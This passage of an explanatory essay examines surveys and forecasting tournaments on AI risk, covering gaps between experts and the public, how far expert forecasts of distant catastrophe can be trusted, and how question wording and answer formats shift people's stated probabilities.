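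The panel's concerns also differed from its estimates of likelihood and severity. Saeri and colleagues asked panellists to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Only 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, although these had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but twentieth in expected severity. This may be partly because every panellist could choose any risk as a concern, whereas only specialists in a risk estimated its severity.

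### How the choice of experts shapes the gap

The three larger groups of experts differed in several ways that could affect their answers.

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Response | Men | At universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Authors and presenters at AI conferences, living in the US | 12% | 74% | 66% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online since 2020, worldwide | 5% completed it | 81% | 77%, including research organisations |
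| Saeri and colleagues | People with experience or publications in AI risk and governance | 20% of those the team could track | 68% | 45% |

The definition of an expert probably matters most. Someone who improves image recognition would count as an expert in the first two surveys but might not in the third. Nearly everyone on the Delphi panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes among the panellists. People seldom choose such work unless they already think the risks are serious. Some panellists also volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. But specialists in AI risk have also thought about it more than most conference speakers have. Their greater alarm could come from knowledge, selection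 or both, and the survey cannot show which.

Gender explains a small part of the gap in the American survey. Among experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. If half the experts had been women, and those women had answered as the women in the sample did, about 50% of experts would have been positive instead of 56%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Ethnicity may explain a little more, since half of the experts were Asian, and Asian adults in the public sample were unusually positive, at 31%.

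Experts' views on AI differ by employer more on some questions than on others. Experts at companies were slightly more likely than those at universities to expect AI to be good for the country (63% against 55%). But 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, nearly the same as the public's 59%, compared with only 39% of company experts. The size of the gap between experts and the public on this question therefore depends on which experts are surveyed.

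Low response rates weaken all these surveys, but they are unlikely to have created the gap on benefits. Only 12% of the American experts replied. For experts as a whole to be no more positive than the public, only about 12% of the experts who didn't reply could have been positive, a smaller share than among the public. The public sample had an even lower response rate, 3%, counting people who declined to join the panel or dropped out. But Pew Research Center could adjust that sample to match the population on age, education and other characteristics. It could not do the same for experts, because no reliable figures describe the whole profession.

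The 3% figure from London is more sensitive to who replied. If researchers whose main worry was existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be nearly 7%.

Question wording can even reverse the gap. In the American survey, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, compared with 39% of experts. For cashiers, 73% of each group expected fewer jobs. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Perhaps experts expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, or perhaps people answer the general question based on their feelings about AI and the specific ones based on what they think it can do.

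### The deficit model

O'Donovan and colleagues say that scientists and policymakers have often explained public mistrust of technology with the *deficit model*, though social research has shown it to be flawed. The model holds that people fear or distrust a technology mainly because they don't understand it. It implies that officials should educate the public, and that they have little to learn from asking people about risk before then.

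Some of the evidence fits the model. In 2024 only a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with 98% of the experts. A third of the public did not know whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. The public also thought AI was less capable than experts did. Only 19% said it would drive better than professional drivers, compared with 51% of experts. People who underestimate a technology's abilities may well underestimate its benefits. Novozhilova and colleagues (2024), cited by Brauner and colleagues, also found that people with more technological competence and familiarity with AI trusted it more.

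Ignorance explains the public's worries about harm less well. If it made people fear AI in general, the public would be more worried than experts about nearly everything, but the two groups were about equally worried about bias and inaccurate information. Ignorance also doesn't easily explain why female experts are much less positive than male experts in the same field. Another study that Brauner and colleagues cite, by Lee and colleagues (2024), found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see greater risks from AI.

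The two groups may also give different answers because AI will affect them differently. The 76% of experts who say AI will probably benefit them and the 43% of the public who say it will probably harm them could both be right. An AI researcher's skills are in demand, while a cashier may lose their job, and learning how the software works would not make the cashier more optimistic.

None of these surveys can show how public opinion would change if people knew more, because experts also differ from the public in income, interests and choice of career. Kahan and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment suggests that more information could divide people instead of moving them all towards the experts' view.

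In the licensing case, suppose most residents expect little good from an AI system that designs medicines. They may not know how much it could speed up research, in which case a clear explanation might change their minds. Or they may doubt that they could afford the medicines, in which case the regulator would do better to add a price condition to the licence. A survey limited to whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks would not distinguish between these two objections.

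## How reliable experts are on distant AI risks

Experts and the public disagree about facts as well as values, and one such fact is how likely an AI catastrophe is. The obvious advice to anyone without specialist knowledge is to believe the experts on such questions. The argument for this kind of deference has three premises:

1. Experts know more about AI than outsiders do.
2. Knowing more makes their estimates of distant risks more accurate.
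3. Outsiders can tell which experts to believe.

If all three are true, an outsider who wants an accurate estimate should adopt the experts' figure. People reasonably rely on the same argument when they trust a structural engineer who says a bridge is safe. AI experts know more about AI than most people do, but the chance that a system will kill 10,000 people also depends on how hospitals, armies and regulators behave, which few computer scientists study. It is harder to show that the experts' knowledge makes their estimates accurate, or that outsiders can choose well between experts who disagree.

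### Practice without feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented errors in expert intuition, while fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

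Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, and some recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics many years ahead don't meet them, even with long experience. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel just as sure of a judgement they have had no chance to learn how to make.

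An AI researcher's skill at improving models is little evidence of skill at predicting whether an AI system will permanently escape human control. Researchers who change how a model learns can often see within days whether its test scores improved, and may develop good intuitions about what works. But no researcher has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so none has had the chance to learn which warning signs come first.

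Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A careful expert might instead calculate a risk step by step, which helps because other people can check the steps. But if nobody has tested the expert's model against events, the expert has had no feedback on it either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed that the chance that an argument is flawed can matter more than the probability it produces.

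### Choosing between two experts

Suppose one specialist advising the regulator in the licensing case puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between experts who disagree, and discussed five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

A novice can start by listening to opposing experts argue. Much of the argument will be too technical to check, but the novice may notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other avoids them. This is some evidence that the first is more reliable, though it may only show who debates better. The novice can also find out how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warns against simply counting them, because a guru's thousand disciples add no support to the guru's opinion if they would have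 believed it whether or not it was true. AI specialists who learned from the same papers and work for the same few companies may not have formed their views independently, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than a simple count would imply.

Credentials and other appraisals by fellow experts show that someone has mastered a subject, but there is no degree in predicting AI catastrophes. When comparing two experts, evidence of bias, such as a financial interest, helps most if it applies to only one of them.

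Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of which experts to trust. A novice can't follow the calculations an astronomer uses to predict an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. After enough correct predictions, the novice has good reason to believe the astronomer about things that nobody else can check. No one can build a track record of predicting human extinction, so researchers have tried to find out whether people who forecast nearer events well agree with each other about distant ones.

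### The extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because the organisers could not reward a correct prediction of extinction, participants also predicted one another's answers to the long-range questions.

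The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. A companion survey of the public found that figures this small also depend on the answer format. Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle who was right. If humanity survives, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, because they gave it a probability of 99.62% and the specialists gave it 97%.

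*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of hearing each other's reasons, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As support for the second explanation, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

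The first of these observations is weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks that only far more advanced AI could kill everyone has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years. Misjudging other people's views is stronger evidence, since it suggests that the most worried participants had not learned what their opponents believed after four months of discussion.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

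By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

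| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Together, these four outcomes probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is close to what a single outcome would provide, because all four reflect the same surprise at how fast language models improved. If they were independent, they would favour that view by about 65 to 1. They are also evidence about the speed of progress, and people can expect rapid progress and still think extinction very unlikely.

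Participants made the opposite mistake on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate.

Educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the clearest evidence in the study for trusting people with knowledge or forecasting skill over people without either. However, individual participants did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These simple predictions had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the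 median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat predicting that current trends would continue.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to believe, but it was almost uncorrelated with how likely participants thought any of the long-term disasters were. This was not a strong test, because the answers to only a fifth of the questions were known and most participants were similarly accurate. Still, the participants' accuracy so far does not help a regulator choose between 3% and 0.38%. In a post written with the organisers, Rose Hadshar had already cautioned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extended to AI, to the distant future or to events without precedent.

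Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores but too low on revenue. Those forecasters were predicting only a year ahead and got feedback when the year ended.

### Experts who forecast repeatedly

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more regular source of forecasts. Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed 339 experts, chosen because policymakers might well consult them. They include leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer many of the same questions.

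In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. Experts also expected faster progress than the public on most other questions, but mostly agreed with superforecasters. However, the experts differed widely from one another. On questions that let people express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

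The next table combines median forecasts from two 2026 reports by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
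| Year AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

All three forecasts for the end of 2026 were probably too low, since METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how important AI would be by 2040, while the public's estimates hardly changed. One would hope for such revisions from people who follow the evidence, but they also mean that an expert figure can be out of date within a year.

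The public's low estimate of a major harm event is surprising, because the public was more pessimistic than experts about major harm in Pew Research Center's survey. The question about a major harm event specified deaths and damage, and the two samples differed. Still, the reversal suggests that people can worry more about AI than experts do without expecting more disasters of this kind.

### What 23% of the panel meant

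One of the panel's best-known results means something different from what the institute first reported. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could outperform the best human workers. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one a 23% chance.

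Critics objected that even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, and that panellists could not choose anything slower. The instructions asked for the best match, so someone who expected less could still pick "slow". The 28% figure therefore combines people who expected modest progress with people who expected almost none.

A more serious objection was that the Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Two experts could both answer 50% for rapid progress when only one of them was very unsure how AI would develop. That expert might see an even chance of a boom that everyone would call rapid and a slump that everyone would call slow. The other might be certain that progress would be ambiguous and that half the panel would call it rapid. The institute corrected its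 report and announcement after a blogger called titotal explained the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The difference matters because the panel's forecasts of catastrophe depend on similar scenarios. In 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress was slow up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress was rapid, the figures were 5% and 10%. A regulator who wants a single number has to know how likely each scenario is, which the percentages from 2025 don't measure. A regulator who treated them as probabilities anyway would still need a catastrophe estimate for moderate progress.

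### The Millennium Prize forecast

An event in September 2026 seemed to settle one of the panel's forecasts, which was about the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. Only one had been solved by 2025. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. The median expert estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so expertise made little difference here.

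About a year later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. The panel's question had strict rules, so this result does not necessarily show that the experts had been far too cautious. The answer is "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports by the deadline that someone has found a solution, by AI or with substantial help from it. Otherwise the answer is "no", even if the mathematics is correct.

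Before the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for a Millennium Prize, its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". It defended the slow pace again on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), after the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven prize problems.

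The two-year wait rules out a prize for either result before the end of 2027. The panel's rule requires a reported solution, not a prize, so an earlier "yes" is possible, but "no" is still more likely for 2027. The 2030 deadline leaves enough time for the full process. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has decided not to claim the prize, but this should make no difference because the question doesn't depend on who collects the money.

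A low forecast for 2027 could therefore have been a good one. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to write the panel's first report, gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Other panellists gave low figures because they thought AI incapable of the work. One expert wrote that current systems did not seem able to do such creative mathematics "at all". That reason has since proved wrong, however the question is eventually settled. Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a low forecast reflected the two-year wait or a misjudgement of the technology.

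### When the expert has something to sell

Mayland's forecast for 2030 was twice the median largely because of a claim by an interested party, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said the company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year and a half. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had no AI product to promote, said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Hassabis was much closer on timing, although a different company published the solution.

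One case doesn't show that company executives are reliable. Many people would have discounted Hassabis's claim because an AI company gains when investors expect breakthroughs, and they would have been right to want more evidence. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

If interests affect experts' answers, those answers should also differ by employer. On the expert panel, differences between industry staff and other specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared AI company employees with academic economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. So working for an AI company does not seem to distort such forecasts much, at least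 in a research survey. Executives speaking in public may have stronger reasons to exaggerate. In Pew Research Center's survey, answers about how far to trust AI companies did differ by employer.

Regulators should correct for an expert's inexperience and interests in different ways. An expert who has never had feedback may be wrong in either direction, so a regulator should allow a wider range around the estimate. An interest usually biases the estimate in a known direction. A company applying for a licence gains if the regulator underestimates the danger, while a group that raises money to prevent AI disasters may gain if people overestimate it. The regulator can ask both for their evidence and give more weight to what either says against its own interest.

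### How much deference the record supports

Regulators have good reason to prefer experts and superforecasters to the public when predicting what AI systems will be able to do next year, but should compare their forecasts with a simple trend. They have much less reason to defer to either group on whether AI will cause a catastrophe decades from now, because specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of eight and neither group has a track record that would show whose are more reliable.

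The lack of feedback about AI catastrophes doesn't make a resident's guess as good as a specialist's, because the resident has had none either and knows less about how one might happen. Specialists can also explain what would have to go wrong, what the safety tests have found and which results would change their minds. Other people can check much of that, even if they can't check the probability a specialist gives for a catastrophe.

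In the licensing case, the regulator could first ask whether the specialists' disagreement affects the decision. If the country would accept a 3% chance of a catastrophe in return for the medicines and cheaper freight, every estimate from 0.1% to 2% supports granting the licence. If it would accept only 0.5%, the decision depends on which specialists are right. Another opinion from the same field would then help less than new evidence, such as results from a limited trial in which the system designs medicines but controls no freight.

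## What survey answers about catastrophic AI risk measure

If a regulator asks residents whether they would accept a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe, most will probably never have considered the question. They will usually answer anyway, and their answers may depend more on the wording than on what they already believed.

### Answers from people without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. On one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, people's answers had changed hardly any more after four years than after two.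 The difference should have been larger if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions on that question and nearly everyone else answered more or less at random.

Researchers call unstable answers from people who have no opinion *non-attitudes*. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can produce much of the same instability in people who do have opinions. Under either explanation, a single answer is weak evidence of what a person thinks.

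George Bishop and colleagues showed in 1980 that people will give opinions about things that do not exist. They asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion, though far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. The answers may still have reflected general attitudes, since someone who distrusts the government may favour repealing almost any act.

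People can also have real values without having a ready answer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but named a higher price for the riskier one when asked what each was worth. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize. Psychologists call preferences like these *constructed*, because people work them out while answering, in a way that depends on the question.

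### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The largest known effect of this kind on an AI question comes from the surveys of the public that accompanied the 2022 extinction tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in its original report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Bridget Williams notes in a post written with the institute that the 912 respondents were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

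In the first survey, the graduates answered in percentages. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both were between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

The institute then asked the same people again, using a different answer format. It showed them ten known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

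The graduates' estimate for AI had fallen from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, although they had been told nothing new about AI. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, which would justify enormous spending on prevention. A chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270, which would justify almost none.

### Anchors in both directions

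*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen or already has in mind. It could have affected both surveys.

Asking for percentages probably raises people's estimates. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the numbers are rarely tiny, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because that looks small. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and that Khan said she had to be an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15%.

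Some surveys make it hard to report very small probabilities. In the survey for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), experts and American voters rated the likelihood of 18 AI risks on a slider from 0 to 100%, marked every 20%. Respondents could not use it to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 30 million chance.

The examples of rare events probably lowered people's answers. Karger said that when his team removed the lowest example from the list, several people gave the lowest number that remained. These respondents may have been bad at estimating small probabilities, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list". If they meant the latter, they were ranking the risk against the listed events rather than estimating its probability.

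But examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, and unlike extinction, stings have a death rate to check guesses against.

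The lower figure is also hard to defend as a considered estimate. Suppose someone has an argument that AI can't cause extinction, but admits a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 1% if it were. By Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's reasoning, the total risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the graduates' median. Few people could be sure enough of any argument about AI to reach 1 in 30 million, though this doesn't show that 2% is right.

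The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to four groups, one for each format with and without examples. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", so someone expressing the same faint worry might choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. That is unlikely to explain more than a small part of a 600,000-fold fall.

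### Whether experts would do the same

As of Karger's September 2024 interview, his team had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. It would probably affect them less than it affected the graduates, since many AI specialists had settled on a figure before the tournament and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If the format lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 100, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 26,000.

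AI researchers' answers depend on how a question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked researchers for the same forecasts in two ways. Some questions asked by which year an event would have a given chance of having happened, such as 50%, and others asked how likely it was to have happened by a given year. The format affected the answers to every forecasting question, and the survey team averaged the two.

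The 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about extinction found something similar. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similar disaster, but 10% for humans losing control of AI and this causing the same outcome. The second disaster is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that the wording mattered.

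### What Australians said they would accept

A survey can avoid asking for probabilities by stating them and asking what people would accept. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 did this with 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
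- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The aviation result is the least informative. Respondents give up nothing by asking for high safety, and few people would say that AI should be more dangerous than a passenger jet. Some may have been thinking of inspections and licences rather than a death rate.

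The last result also suggests that many respondents did not mean the aviation standard as a strict numerical limit. If the half who didn't refuse the 1% risk would have accepted it, then at least 44% of the sample both demanded aviation-level safety and would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. Suppose "catastrophe" means the death of a tenth of humanity within the next 75 years. A 1% chance of that is over 100,000 expected deaths a year, about 700 times the number who die in commercial aviation. The two answers may still be consistent, because people may generally want AI to be as safe as flying but make an exception for something that would add 20 years to their lives, as the 1% question offered.

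The question about a 10-year delay is better evidence of what people value because it states the trade-off and both probabilities, so respondents can answer without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Support was lower for the longer delay, so at least some people considered its length. It is less clear whether they considered the probabilities. If 80% would also have supported a 10-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the answers would show only that people want less risk. Many Americans also expect little good from AI, so a delay would not seem like much of a loss to them.

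### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel writes that commercial flying carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeated both comparisons the next day. Neither article shows the calculation, but the figures fit one based on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction.

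1. Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion people = 30.4 million expected deaths.
2. A smaller catastrophe: (2% − 0.38%) × 800 million people = 13 million expected deaths.
3. Total: 43.4 million deaths over 75 years, or about 578,000 a year.
4. Ratio: 578,000 ÷ 150 = about 3,900.

The same calculation gives about 28,000 for the AI experts' estimates of 12% and 3%. Noetel also compares the risk to five Dreamliner aircraft crashing every day. Since 578,000 deaths a year is about 1,580 a day, or roughly five aircraft carrying 300 people each, this reconstruction is probably close to the original.

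The calculation assumes that the smaller catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum to count as one, and that the population stays at eight billion. It also spreads the deaths evenly over 75 years, although the forecasters thought there was a 98% chance that no such catastrophe would happen. Five crashes a day is therefore a misleading way to describe a small chance of an enormous loss.

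The ratio compares expected deaths per year worldwide, although Noetel introduces it with a risk per flight. The two aviation figures are consistent if people take about 4.5 billion flights a year. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million would give 600,000, but that number is meaningless because it compares the risk from 75 years of AI with the risk from a single flight.

For any one person, the ratio depends on how often they fly. On the same assumptions, each person has about a 0.54% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2100. Someone who takes one flight a year until then has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of dying in a crash, so they are about 2,200 times as likely to die in an AI catastrophe. Someone who flies every week is about 40 times as likely to die in an AI catastrophe as in a crash.

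A more serious weakness is that the airline figure counts deaths in real accidents, while the AI figure rests on percentages that people gave for an unprecedented event. If a different answer format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 3,900, the gap would disappear, and the graduates' estimate fell by far more than that when the format changed. If it lowered them by a factor of 100, AI would still be 39 times as deadly as flying. The comparison gives some reason to think that AI is less safe than flying, but it doesn't support any particular multiple.

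### Dividing a budget between disasters

People may not choose the best way to achieve a goal even when they know the goal and the probabilities. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between three unnamed threats to humanity. For each threat, participants saw how likely the disaster was and how much the money would reduce that chance. Their goal was to maximize the chance that none of the three disasters happened.

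Humanity has to survive every threat, so the chance of success is a product:

P(survive all) = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a threat with no extra spending, *a* is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that threat, and *v* is the share of the budget the threat gets. The first money should go to the threat with the lowest *s*/*a*.

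Suppose the chances of surviving two threats are 40% and 80%, and spending the whole budget on either threat would raise the chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points. Spending everything on the second makes the chance of surviving both 40% × 90% = 36%. Splitting the money evenly gives 45% × 85%, or about 38%, and spending everything on the first gives 50% × 80% = 40%. A 10-point increase helps more where survival is less likely because it is a larger proportional increase.

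Participants rightly gave more money to threats that money could reduce more. But they responded too little to how dangerous each threat already was, and on average they spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that peaks at 1.10 for an equal three-way split, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Averaging across participants may exaggerate this, since if two people each put everything on a different threat, their average is an even split between the two.

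Elga and colleagues then tried two other wordings with new participants. One described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. The other also gave the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance, the information needed to find the best answer. Neither wording helped, and 59% of those who saw the multiplying factor failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. Among the 2,072 people who passed the checks, answers were similar across the three versions, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.90.

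These answers stayed fairly stable when the wording changed but were still wrong, so stability doesn't show that an answer is good. Participants saw abstract threats, and policymakers might do better, but a consultation that asked residents to divide a safety budget would probably measure their arithmetic more than their values. Elga and colleagues suggest offering a choice between complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk.

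### Which answers can bear weight

Single probabilities are the weakest kind of answer, and even surveys that all use percentages can disagree. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) mentions an earlier American survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Yes-or-no questions don't solve the problem, because someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 could reasonably answer either way. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) used such a question and found that 25% of Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years.

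Comparisons between risks hold up better. In the institute's first survey, the graduates' median for AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from all causes. In the second it was half, even though both medians had fallen more than 500,000-fold. Elsey and Moss asked about 1,450 British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction, and 9% named AI. In a YouGov poll that supplied a list, 17% picked it. AI came well below nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics in both, though climate change and nuclear weapons swapped first and second place. A regulator could use such a ranking to decide which risks to explain first, but not to tell how likely people think any of them is.

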